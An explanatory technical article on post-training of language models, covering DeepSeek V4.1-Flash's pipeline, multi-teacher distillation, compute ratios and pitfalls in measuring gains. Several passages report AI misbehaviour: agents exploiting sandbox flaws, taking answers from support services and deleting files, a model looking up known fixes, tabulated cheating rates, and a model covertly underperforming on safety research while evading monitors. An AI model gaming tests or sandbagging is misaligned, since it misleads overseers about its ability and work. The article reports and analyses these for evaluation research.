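The attempts in the third step matter because some flaws are hard to see until an agent tries to solve the task. If every attempt fails the same check, the inspection agent can examine whether the description left something out. However, agents built on similar models may miss the same flaws, and DeepSeek doesn't report how many flawed tasks get through. Cursor's synthetic tasks had a simpler safeguard, since each deleted feature had already worked in the original program.

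### From a user's complaint to a training environment

DeepSeek also turns the model's failures in everyday work into training tasks. Suppose an employee reports that the model entered the same invoice twice in an accounting program. Training on the real program would be slow and risky, so the pipeline uses a recording of the session to build a mock version that accepts the same inputs, returns the same kind of output and enforces the same rules.

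The pipeline then recreates the conditions of the failure, including the available tools and how the user gave the instructions. If the mistake happened over several turns, the environment also has several turns. Adding a check, such as whether exactly one invoice exists at the end, turns the complaint into a task that the model can attempt thousands of times.

Cursor's real-time training uses users' reactions more directly, as rewards. DeepSeek's method gives a cleaner and repeatable signal, but training on it helps users only if the reconstruction captures what they were unhappy about.

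### Longer training and merged checkpoints

In DeepSeek's plots, benchmark scores keep improving as the number of reinforcement learning steps increases. In one series of runs, the model used a harness with a single command-line tool. Extending the maximum context to a million tokens further improved scores on very long tasks, such as those in Terminal-Bench 3.0. Scores on DeepSWE also rose when the model trained with several versions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and when it trained with a mixture of harnesses from different developers.

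These curves are good evidence that more training on the new tasks helped. But they don't compare the old and new tasks over the same number of steps, so they can't show how much of the gain came from the quality of the tasks and how much from the amount of training.

The curves also have breaks because DeepSeek merged checkpoints between runs. It combined the weights of models trained with different harnesses or settings and started the next run from the result. DeepSeek reports that merging raised scores further and reduced the number of tokens the model needed, but gives no figures.

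Merging weights can harm performance, as Sheng and colleagues found when they averaged their mathematics and puzzle models. DeepSeek's runs probably conflicted less because many of them used similar tasks in different harnesses. Later reinforcement learning could also recover some of the lost performance.

### Millions of sandboxes

Each agent rollout needs a sandbox, an isolated computing environment where the agent can run programs. DeepSeek-V4's training system managed hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, and V4.1-Flash's needed millions. One machine could initially run about 1,000 containers without slowing down, and engineers raised that limit to more than 2,500. At that density, a million containers need about 400 machines instead of 1,000.

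Long rollouts also need protection from interruptions, because other jobs may take over the hardware at any time. Restarting interrupted rollouts from the beginning would bias the training data towards short rollouts. If there is a 10% chance of interruption in every ten minutes, a ten-minute rollout finishes on its first try 90% of the time, but a 100-minute rollout does so only 35% of the time. *DeepSeek-V4* avoids this by saving each token as the model generates it, so an interrupted rollout can resume where it stopped.

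A milder form of the same bias appears when training doesn't wait for the slowest rollouts. Short rollouts finish first and fill the early batches, so DeepSeek discards some of them until the mix of lengths settles.

Agents often tried to cheat or broke their environments by accident. Some exploited security flaws in the sandbox software or obtained answers from a supporting service, and others deleted files the system needed. DeepSeek now restricts what each sandbox can reach and counts a crash that the agent causes as a failed attempt. Counting crashes as failures closes the loophole Composer learned to use when Cursor discarded rollouts with invalid tool calls. Some agents still looked for exploits during the final evaluations, even though DeepSeek had restricted their internet access and removed project histories and leftover files.

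### What the architecture contributed

An agent working on a large project reads far more text than it writes, because most of its context is files, test results and other tool output. V4.1-Flash's architecture reduces the compute needed for reading. The first 20 of its 40 layers process the input, and the other 20 get most of their information about the input from the output of the first 20. The model therefore uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes.

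The attention records that grow with text length take up 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needed. A context of a million tokens therefore takes 0.9 GB instead of roughly 3.6 GB. The computation needed to generate each token grows by only a quarter as the context lengthens from 4,000 to a million tokens.

DeepSeek presents these savings mainly as a way to serve customers more cheaply, but they also apply to rollouts. The system pauses unfinished rollouts whenever it updates the weights and keeps their attention records so that they can resume. Smaller records leave room for more long rollouts at once. A small additional network that predicts several tokens ahead speeds up both serving and training.

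The architecture therefore probably contributed to the agent scores indirectly, by making it practical to train on very long tasks. DeepSeek doesn't report how many GPU-hours its reinforcement learning took, so outsiders can't estimate how much extra training the compute savings allowed.

### Merging more than 40 teachers

In the last stage, DeepSeek distilled more than 40 teacher models into one student. DeepSeek-V4 had used more than ten teachers, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the same kind of distillation with twelve. The method, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, comes from MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model that Xiaomi described in January 2026. According to Lambert, the latest GPT models also use it.

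The student writes an answer to a prompt, and the system sends that answer to the teacher for the relevant domain. The teacher doesn't write its own answer. It reads the student's and gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position. Training then reduces

KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = Σ π(v) · log(π(v) / π_teacher(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, π is the student and π_teacher is the chosen specialist.

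A version that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote, with log(π_teacher / π) as that token's advantage. If the student gave the token a probability of 20%, the advantage is +1.1 when the teacher gives it 60% and −1.4 when the teacher gives it 5%. Each token gets its own advantage, unlike in GRPO.

Estimating the sum from one sampled token takes less computation but is noisy. Suppose the student gives two tokens probabilities of 90% and 10%, and the teacher gives each 50%. The full sum is 0.37. The one-token estimate is 0.59 nine times out of ten and −1.61 the rest of the time, so it is right only on average. DeepSeek found that such estimates often made training unstable, and it instead computes the full sum over a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens.

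The extra precision may not always be worth the cost. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared the one-token version with one that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, and the simpler version did slightly better. They also tested distillation against other ways of combining specialists in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. All methods started from the same fine-tuned 30B Qwen model. A score of 0 means no improvement on that model, and 1 means matching the specialists:

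| Way of combining the three domains | Score |
|---|---|
| Multi-teacher on-policy distillation | 0.94 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 0.88 |
| Task arithmetic on the specialists' weights | 0.86 |
| SFT on the specialists' rollouts | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.78 |
| Average of the specialists' weights | 0.33 |

Microsoft merged its specialists by SFT on their rollouts, a method that came fourth in this comparison. But the differences between the top methods are small, and joint reinforcement learning beat distillation on AIME 2025 by 52.7% to 51.5%.

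Distillation reached its final level in instruction following and software engineering after 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain, compared with at least 150,000 for joint reinforcement learning. This comparison leaves out the training of the teachers, each of which had already used at least 150,000 samples. A more convincing advantage of distillation is that separate teams can develop specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain doesn't force the others to restart.

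At full scale, the student usually came close to its teachers. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores before and after the merger. On AIME 2025, the student rose from 89.3% to 94.1%, just above the best teacher's 93.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 67.8% to 73.4%, just below the teacher's 74.2%. In web research, however, the student gained only about three of a possible nine points, and its creative writing score fell by four points.

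A stronger teacher doesn't always help. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with a much larger, stronger Qwen model, the student scored 51.6% on AIME 2026 instead of 65.3%, which was below its starting score. With the 64-token version, training collapsed. The original specialist and the student came from the same model, so their token probabilities were already similar. The larger model's probabilities differed from the student's by nearly five times as much. DeepSeek allows teachers whose architectures differ from the student's. It may avoid this problem because its teachers come from its own related models, but it has published no test of that.

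Students can also nearly match their teachers on the training tasks but lose ability elsewhere. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, trained specialists from the already post-trained Qwen3-8B and distilled them back into that model. The students reached 97% of their teachers' scores on easier mathematics benchmarks but fell 8.6 points below the starting model on harder contests.

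The specialists had lost 11.4 points on those contests, so they probably caused some of the student's loss. But the student still lost three points when the teacher was Qwen3-32B, which was better at the contests than the student. The loss disappeared when the researchers used both a stronger teacher and broader data. This supports DeepSeek's decision to run the final stage on data from all its domains.

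### Data, algorithm and base model

DeepSeek barely changed its algorithm, so its conclusion that the algorithm contributed little to the gains is partly a result of that choice. It doesn't show how much a better algorithm would have added. The conclusion also covers only post-training. In the launch announcement, DeepSeek (2026) credits "new pretraining methods" as well as reinforcement learning on a larger scale.

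The base model had improved a good deal. V4.1-Flash has almost twice as many parameters as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* puts the figure for V4-Flash at more than 32 trillion. The table also includes V4-Pro, a larger model of the previous generation:

| Stage | Benchmark | V4-Flash | V4-Pro | V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | 69.5 | 76.8 | 79.4 |
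| Base model | MATH | 57.4 | 64.5 | 61.1 |
| Base model | MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.3 | 73.5 | 74.1 |
| Base model | SimpleQA Verified (factual recall) | 30.1 | 55.2 | 42.3 |
| Finished model | GPQA Diamond (science) | 89.9 | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Finished model | MathArena Apex (mathematics) | 58.6 | 65.3 | 65.6 |
| Finished model | DeepSWE (software engineering) | 54.4 | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Finished model | Terminal-Bench 3.0 (command line) | 7.6 | 11.8 | 30.0 |
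| Finished model | AutomationBench (office work) | 37.7 | 43.2 | 54.8 |

The 20-point gain over V4-Flash on DeepSWE therefore combines a better base model with better post-training. V4-Pro is a fairer comparison because its base model did about as well as V4.1-Flash's in programming and mathematics and better in factual recall. After post-training, the two models were still close in science and mathematics, but V4.1-Flash was 11 to 18 points ahead on the three agent benchmarks. This lead is the best evidence for DeepSeek's explanation, because the company added the most new environments for agent tasks.

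Comparing V4.1-Flash with its predecessors does not isolate the effect of the new tasks. V4.1-Flash had the lowest loss of the three base models on DeepSeek's private text, and its pretraining data contained newer code. In both the chess experiments and Cursor's experiments, models with lower loss before reinforcement learning tended to perform better after it. V4.1-Flash also had more reinforcement learning than its predecessors. A controlled test would train the same base model for the same number of steps on the old and the new tasks, but DeepSeek has not published one.

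An earlier update to V4-Flash comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training. According to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, DeepSeek improved the model through new fine-tuning, so comparing the versions before and after that update would keep pretraining fixed. The V4.1-Flash results list the predecessor only as V4-Flash, without specifying which version.

Nor did the training procedure stay entirely the same. DeepSeek merged checkpoints between runs, generated rollouts without waiting for the slowest, and taught the model to follow an effort setting between 1 and 100. It did this with a penalty on long reasoning that shrinks as the setting rises:

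penalty = min(C_max, k₀ · e^(−(b − b_min)/τ) · length / L)

Here b is the effort setting, b_min is the lowest setting used in training, L is a reference length and C_max caps the penalty. The constant k₀ sets how strongly the penalty discourages long answers, and τ sets how quickly the penalty fades as effort rises. If τ were 25, for example, the penalty per token at effort 100 would be 5% of the penalty at effort 25. GRPO compares each attempt only with others at the same setting, so the model isn't penalised for thinking longer when the user asked it to.

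Longer reasoning can't account for all of V4.1-Flash's gain over V4-Flash on DeepSWE. V4.1-Flash scores 66.0% at effort 25 and 74.2% at effort 100, where it generates about 2.5 times as many tokens. Even the lower score is well above V4-Flash's 54.4% at maximum effort.

The choice of harness matters about as much. With the same weights and maximum effort, V4.1-Flash scored between 65.5% and 74.2% on DeepSWE across eight harness configurations. The highest score, which is the published one, came from the harness the benchmark's official setup requires. The lowest is still 11 points above the V4-Flash result.

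On the hardest tasks, V4.1-Flash remains behind the best closed models. It scored 31.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 51.8% for Claude Opus 5, and DeepSeek acknowledges that expert scientific work is a weakness. Franzen (2026), who covered the launch for VentureBeat, wrote that early outside evidence pointed more to good performance for the price than to a clear lead in ability.

### Agents that run post-training

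DeepSeek's agents write and repair tasks, but other agents can run the whole post-training process. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions and scripts for planning experiments, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. They tested the system on PostTrainBench, which gives an agent a small base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU. The test uses seven benchmarks and four base models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters.

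| System | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models without post-training | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, command line only | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with AutoTrainess | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4, command line only | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess | 26.9 |
| The developers' own post-trained versions | 51.1 |

GPT-5.4 ran in OpenAI's Codex harness, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in OpenCode. With AutoTrainess, GPT-5.4 closed about 45% of the gap between the base models and their developers' post-trained versions. The developers used far more computation, but they were building general assistants, while the agent could train a separate model for each benchmark.

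Some of the agents' gains came from fitting the model to the test. In the first two hours, they mostly matched their prompts and answer formats to the benchmark and looked for training data similar to it. Later they generated examples aimed at the remaining errors. Changing the prompt template improved results in 7 of 31 cases, choosing benchmark-like data in 8 of 26, and preference training such as DPO in only 1 of 35.

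The agents restarted from pretrained weights less readily than the Llama 3, R1 and MAI-Thinking-1 teams did. They continued from their best checkpoint 322 times and went back to the base model 133 times, probably because ten hours left little time to start over.

Yu and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to test them, using GPT-5.4 to train a 4B Qwen model. The full system scored 32.6. Without the training scripts it scored 20.2, below the 26.7 the agent scored with no help. This may be because the remaining parts depend on the scripts, or because scores vary a lot from run to run. The researchers give no margins of error. Across the full system's runs, the agent trained and evaluated a model 111 times and kept an improvement seven times.

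## Measuring the contribution: compute, comparable units and misleading scores

Few developers publish the controlled comparisons that would show how much post-training added to a model. Many do disclose how many GPUs, the processors that carry out the training, each stage occupied and for how long. Multiplying the two gives GPU-hours, a rough measure of cost. Lambert compares what three developers spent on pretraining and on reinforcement learning (RL):

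| Model | Pretraining, million GPU-hours | RL, million GPU-hours | RL relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 2.66 | 0.14 | about 5% |
| Beam (October 2026) | under 4.1 | about 7.1 | over 1.7 times |
| Inkling 2 Small (November 2026) | about 0.11 (estimated) | about 0.44 | about 4 times |

### The arithmetic behind the ratios

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the American company's first open-weight model, a mixture-of-experts network with 501 billion parameters, of which it uses 23 billion for each token. Pretraining took just under four weeks on 6,144 GPUs, and reinforcement learning took four weeks on about 10,500. Four weeks are 672 hours, so:

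pretraining: 6,144 × 672 ≈ 4.1 million GPU-hours

reinforcement learning: 10,500 × 672 ≈ 7.1 million GPU-hours

ratio: 7.1 / 4.1 ≈ 1.7

Lambert writes "more than 1.7" because pretraining finished a little early. But the ratio could also be lower than 1.7, because the reinforcement learning figure may be too high. The technical report describes capacity "reaching" 1,920 GPUs for updating the weights and 8,576 for generating rollouts, and the total of about 10,500 sounds like a peak rather than an average. If the average was 8,000, the ratio would be 1.3. The rollout counts are also imprecise. The abstract gives over 100 million rollouts for the reinforcement learning run, while a later section gives more than 80 million for the production jobs and reaches 100 million only by adding preliminary tests and the final distillation.

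The ratio for Inkling 2 Small, a 594-billion-parameter model from the American company Thinking Machines, is less certain. The developer disclosed that pretraining took under three days but not how many GPUs it used, so Lambert assumed about 1,500. If it used 3,000, the ratio would be two instead of four. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) also attributes part of the model's improvement to "more efficient pre-training", and using less compute for pretraining raises the ratio just as using more for reinforcement learning does. Beam's reinforcement learning took about 16 times as many GPU-hours as Inkling's, although Beam's ratio is less than half as high.

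### Spending across a whole company

The SemiAnalysis estimate that Lambert cites covers all compute at Anthropic and OpenAI combined. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pretraining's share falls from 67% to 7%, while the share of post-training and reinforcement learning rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are projections, but the shift was still fast. In June 2025, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and Kourabi, 2025), a report from the same firm, still described spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining.

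A split of 55% to 7% is a ratio of almost eight, far above Beam's 1.7. Part of the difference comes from repeated post-training of one base model. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the GPT-4o base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came only from post-training and reinforcement learning. A company-wide figure also includes experiments and abandoned runs, which a ratio for one finished model excludes.

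Some of the money pays for monitoring and scoring the rollouts. Lambert notes that after a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI put the overhead of monitoring its models' written reasoning at about 20% of the compute needed to run the monitored models. Using language models to grade answers takes additional compute.

### Why GPU-hours overstate the arithmetic

A GPU does much less arithmetic per hour when generating text than when training on existing text. In pretraining, all the tokens of a passage are known, so the GPU can process thousands of them together each time it loads a set of weights from memory. In a rollout, the model has to choose each token before it can start on the next. The GPU has to reload the weights at every step and uses them on only one new token per rollout, so it spends much of its time waiting for memory.

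GRPO makes this worse by requiring several attempts at every task, which is why Patel and Kourabi call reinforcement learning "inference heavy". At peak capacity, 82% of the GPUs in Beam's run were generating rollouts.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. During pretraining, Beam's GPUs achieved 21% of their theoretical maximum arithmetic. Suppose the GPUs that updated the weights during reinforcement learning did equally well, but those generating rollouts achieved only 5%. Since both stages lasted about four weeks, the ratio of arithmetic would be

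(1,920 × 21% + 8,576 × 5%) / (6,144 × 21%) ≈ 0.64

Reinforcement learning would then have used 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining but done about two thirds as much arithmetic. The 5% is an assumption, and the real figure depends heavily on how many rollouts each GPU handles at once.

GPU-hours also leave out other hardware. Marshall (2026) reports in VentureBeat's *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection started about 1.3 billion sandboxes, including those for evaluations and experiments, and that they needed up to 883,006 virtual CPUs at once. Pretraining doesn't need CPUs on anything like this scale, so GPU-hours can understate reinforcement learning's share of the cost even while overstating its share of the arithmetic.

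### Cost is not contribution

A training stage's share of GPU-hours doesn't measure its contribution. Pretraining used 37% of the GPU-hours for Beam, but without it, reinforcement learning would have received practically no rewards and the other 63% would have been wasted.

The compute a stage needs per point gained also depends on how far the developer scaled it. Suppose a model gains five points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute, which is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Scaling from 10,000 GPU-hours to ten million then takes three tenfold steps and adds 15 points. The last step uses 90% of the compute and adds a third of the gain. DeepSeek-R1 was at the low-compute end of such a curve. It scored about twice as high on AIME 2024 as V3, which has the same pretrained weights, and its post-training used about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining.

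Comparing Beam with Inkling 2 Small also shows how poorly compute predicts the result. On version 1.1 of the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, Thinking Machines Lab reports 72.1% for Inkling, while Reflection AI reports 40.2% for Beam after the final distillation, even though Beam used far more GPU-hours at both stages. The scores can't be used to rank the two methods, because the companies' tasks, data and test settings differed and Beam's training also covered mathematics, web search and office work.

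It is hard to tell how much the compute used in Beam's run contributed to particular abilities. Reflection AI used no web search tasks in the first 83% of the run, and for long stretches it trained only on mathematics, science and programming or only on software engineering. The score on BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, still rose from 50.1 at 27% of the run to 57.9 at 83%. DeepSWE accuracy rose from 35% to 41% in the last fifth of the run, when the engineers introduced a harder set of software tasks. Some of that gain may have come from the new tasks rather than from nearly six more days of computation.

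### Compute-equivalent gain

A better unit would measure what a stage achieved. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Davidson, Denain and colleagues converted improvements into compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match them. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of pretraining compute, the formula is

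gain = 10^(points from the improvement / points from tenfold pretraining compute)

Suppose ten times as much pretraining compute adds 8 points to a benchmark score, and post-training adds 12. The gain from post-training then equals one and a half tenfold increases in pretraining compute, or about 32 times as much compute (10^1.5).

Davidson and colleagues applied this idea to published results, without running new experiments, for five kinds of improvement: tool use, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among several solutions, and generating better training data. Most improved performance as much as increasing pretraining compute more than fivefold would, and some as much as increasing it more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training cost. Several of the methods don't change the model's weights, so the researchers' use of "post-training" covers more than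 SFT and reinforcement learning.

Their work predates the large reinforcement learning runs, and the low cost no longer holds. If post-training takes r times as much compute as pretraining, the developer could have spent the same total on a pretraining run 1 + r times as large. Post-training is the better use of compute only if its gain is greater than 1 + r. At a cost of 1%, almost any improvement passes. With the GPU-hour ratios above, the threshold is about 1.05 for DeepSeek-R1, 2.7 for Beam and 5 for Inkling 2 Small. A fivefold gain, which looked like a bargain in 2023, would only break even at Inkling's ratio. (This assumes that a developer can keep finding good text for a larger pretraining run, which may not be true.)

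### Where the conversion breaks down

The points are in the exponent, so small errors in them change the gain a lot. In the example, if tenfold pretraining compute added 6 points instead of 8, the gain would be 100, and if it added 10, the gain would be 16. An error of up to two points in the benefit of post-training could put the gain anywhere from 18 to 56.

The result also depends on the test. OpenAI's raters preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3. OpenAI pretrained both sizes on the same number of tokens, so the larger one took about 135 times as much compute. By the raters' judgement, post-training was worth at least that increase. Post-training lowered scores on reading comprehension and translation, so its compute multiplier on those tests was below one, and neither figure measures InstructGPT's general ability.

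For some tests, the compute-equivalent gain may have no finite value. This would be true of AIME if no amount of next-token training could bring a base model to R1-Zero's 77.9%. The unit also assumes that post-training adds a fixed benefit, but in the chess experiments the benefit of reinforcement learning grew with the amount of pretraining. A gain measured on a small model may therefore be quite different on a large one.

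The conversion is more reliable when developers measure loss within one family of models. Reflection AI used the same kind of fitted curve to choose Beam's architecture and data that Microsoft AI used for MAI-Thinking-1. Reflection AI's engineers treated efficiency changes of less than 5% as noise from the training seed and sampling, and found that models with fewer than half a billion active parameters provided little useful information.

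The estimate of how much compute a new recipe is worth depends on the scaling curve's floor, the loss it approaches as compute grows, which nobody observes directly. Suppose the curve's exponent is −0.1, and with the same compute the old recipe reaches a loss of 1.52 and the new one reaches 1.50. The new recipe is then worth 1.5 times the compute if the floor is 1.0, but 2.6 times if the floor is 1.3. If a recipe's loss is below the fitted floor, the factor can't be calculated.

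Tests on small models can also mislead because they use less data. Beam's full pretraining run went through its code 2.3 times on average, but a small test model could train on code from the same collection without repeating any. A data mix that relied on a small set of excellent files would then do better in the test than in the full run, which would have to repeat those files many times. Reflection AI shrank each source in proportion to the length of the test run, so that small models repeated it about as often as the large one would.

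None of this applies easily to post-training. Developers use reinforcement learning to raise task scores, not to make the model better at predicting ordinary text, so they can't use loss to measure its benefit. They have to use the task scores, which have their own problems.

### Weak baselines

The most basic error is to test the base model in a way that understates its ability. In Karan and Du's experiments, reinforcement learning appeared to add 29 points on MATH500, but the gain shrank to 9.5 points when the base model was sampled at a lower temperature. If a tenfold increase in pretraining compute added 8 points on this test, changing the baseline alone would reduce the compute-equivalent gain from about 4,000-fold to about 15-fold.

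Worked examples in the prompt can have a similar effect, as they did for GPT-3, and so can a grader that accepts more than one answer format. A base model that has never learned when to stop may solve a problem correctly and then continue with an invented question, and a grader that checks only the last number will mark the answer wrong. The comparison is fairer when equal effort goes into finding a good prompt for each model, because a shared prompt may suit only the trained one.

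### Longer thinking

A reasoning model may also score higher because it writes more. This helps users who are willing to wait and pay, but it differs from making better use of the same number of tokens. Developers can separate the two by plotting accuracy against output length. Reflection AI did this for Beam on DeepSWE, comparing the model after SFT with three checkpoints from reinforcement learning. The later checkpoints scored higher at similar lengths and reached similar scores with fewer tokens. They also kept improving at effort settings where the SFT model no longer did. Beam therefore showed both kinds of gain, which a single score at maximum effort would have combined.

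Reflection AI's technology chief, Ioannis Antonoglou, told Marshall that if developers naively apply a token penalty to make a model brief, the model "will just learn to not solve the task". Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a serious attempt incurs a penalty of 0.1, and the model succeeds 5% of the time. Trying then earns −0.05 on average, while giving up at once incurs almost no penalty. At a 30% success rate, trying earns +0.2 on average, so it is the better choice. Antonoglou said the company overcame this problem with a very large amount of reinforcement learning.

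Tokens are not a perfect unit of effort either, because larger models use more compute for each one. Meta's Muse Spark Open uses 42 billion parameters per token, so by Marshall's calculation each of its tokens takes about 1.8 times as much compute as one of Beam's.

### Rewards that contained no information

In 2025, a set of experiments showed how easily researchers could credit the wrong part of a pipeline. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning and changed only the reward:

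| Reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Deliberately wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Random | 21.4 |
| Answer in the right format | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, but random rewards often failed on Llama and OLMo models.

Qwen2.5-Math often works through problems by writing code, which tends to help even though it doesn't run the code. Training reinforced this existing behavior even when rewards were unrelated to correctness, raising the share of answers containing such code from 65% to over 90%.

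Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards, which should cancel out on average, to GRPO's limit on how far one batch can move a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, the limit can stop a token at 90% from falling below 72%, but it can't stop the token's rise because the upper bound would be 108%. The limit therefore blocks some random decreases for likely tokens but none of the increases, so the model drifts towards outputs that were already likely. Without the limit, random rewards no longer brought a consistent improvement. This mechanism fills the gap in Clay and colleagues' explanation of their own random-reward result.

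A gain on this model is therefore weak evidence that a new reward or algorithm works. A run with random rewards is a much better baseline than the untrained model. Correct rewards raised the MATH-500 score by 29 points over the untrained model, but only about 8 points over random rewards. Results from several model families would be even more convincing.

### Tests the model has already seen

Memorised test questions may explain part of the Qwen result. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6% of the questions, but for none of those in a test released after the model. When they trained the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which it could not have seen, correct rewards helped but random ones did not.

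Contamination, the presence of test answers in the training data, can make the contribution of post-training look smaller or larger than it is. If the base model already gives the memorised answers, post-training can add little to its score. If the base model has memorised the answers but fails to give them when asked, post-training may train it to do so, and the gain will look like better reasoning.

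Developers try to remove test questions from the training data, but their filters miss some. For Beam's post-training tasks, Reflection AI split every text into overlapping sequences of seven characters. It scored each pair of texts by dividing the number of distinct sequences they shared by the number that appeared in either, and excluded a training task if it scored 0.80 or more against any test question. This catches copies with small edits. But if a 300-character question appears word for word inside a 3,000-character document, the score is only about 0.10, because the question contains about 294 sequences and the document about 2,994. Reflection AI acknowledges that paraphrases and translations also get through. The surest remedy is to use a test written after all the training data, including the data used to train any teacher model.

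### Random variation and the best checkpoint

Scores on small tests are noisy. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each of AIME's 30 problems, its score from one attempt at each has a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. Averaging 16 attempts per problem reduces that to 2.3 points, but the model may still happen to be better at those 30 problems than at similar ones. Averaging also doesn't show how much the score would change if the developer trained the model again with a different random seed.

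Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score and reporting that score inflates the result. If a developer tests 20 equally good checkpoints, whose scores each have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. The score of a base model tested only once has no such bias. The developer can avoid the bias by choosing the checkpoint on one test and reporting its score on another.

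### Cheating and withheld effort

The usual assumption is that a passed test means a solved problem. Cursor's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, which had looked up the known fix in most of its successful attempts, showed how wrong that can be, and models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

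| Model | Runs in which the model cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Google made both the third and the last model in the table, so cheating rates can vary a lot even within one company. These rates may not apply to ordinary benchmarks, which may offer fewer opportunities to cheat. As an illustration, suppose two models each solve half the problems on a test honestly. If one cheats on 0.8% of the rest and the other on 50.9%, and the grader never notices, they score 50.4% and 75.5%. Post-training can produce a gap like this by rewarding shortcuts, and the benchmark scores would make it look like a difference in ability.

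Scores can also be too low. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did worse on some coding tasks when the prompt presented them as safety research. On matched tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items under that framing and about 16% when the prompt presented the work as capabilities research. It gave no sign that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect the underperformance. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

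The model had the skill to score 16%, so the lower score shows that it did not fully use that skill. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, but it did not find the exact cause. Because pass rates depend on both ability and willingness, and post-training changes both, a developer who tested only the safety version would have underestimated how much ability training had added.

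### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To attribute a difference in scores to post-training, an experimenter needs to keep the following the same for both models:

- **Starting weights.** Both should start from the same checkpoint, after any mid-training. INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air come close to this.
- **Prompting effort.** Each model should have a prompt, an answer format and a sampling temperature that suit it, chosen with equal care.
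- **Harness and access.** Tools, time limits and internet access should match. Reflection AI's BrowseComp record for Beam starts at 27% of the run because the company changed its search system at that point.
- **Thinking budget.** The number of attempts and tokens should be equal, or the experimenter should publish the whole curve of accuracy against length. Where model sizes differ, compute per answer is the better measure.
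- **Test and grader.** The version, the scoring code and the wording of the tasks should be identical, and the problems should be newer than the training data of both models and their teachers.
- **Rules on cheating.** The same auditor should read the successful rollouts of both models and remove those that exploited the test.
- **Repetition.** Both sides need the same number of evaluation runs and the same method for choosing a checkpoint. Several training runs with different seeds would show whether the difference is larger than chance.

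To find out which part of the pipeline produced a gain, experimenters must keep the other parts fixed. When they compare a new algorithm with an old one, both should use the same tasks and the same amount of training. If they are testing new tasks instead, the algorithm should stay the same. For a claim about efficiency, total compute must also match, including the compute used for any teacher model that wrote the training examples.
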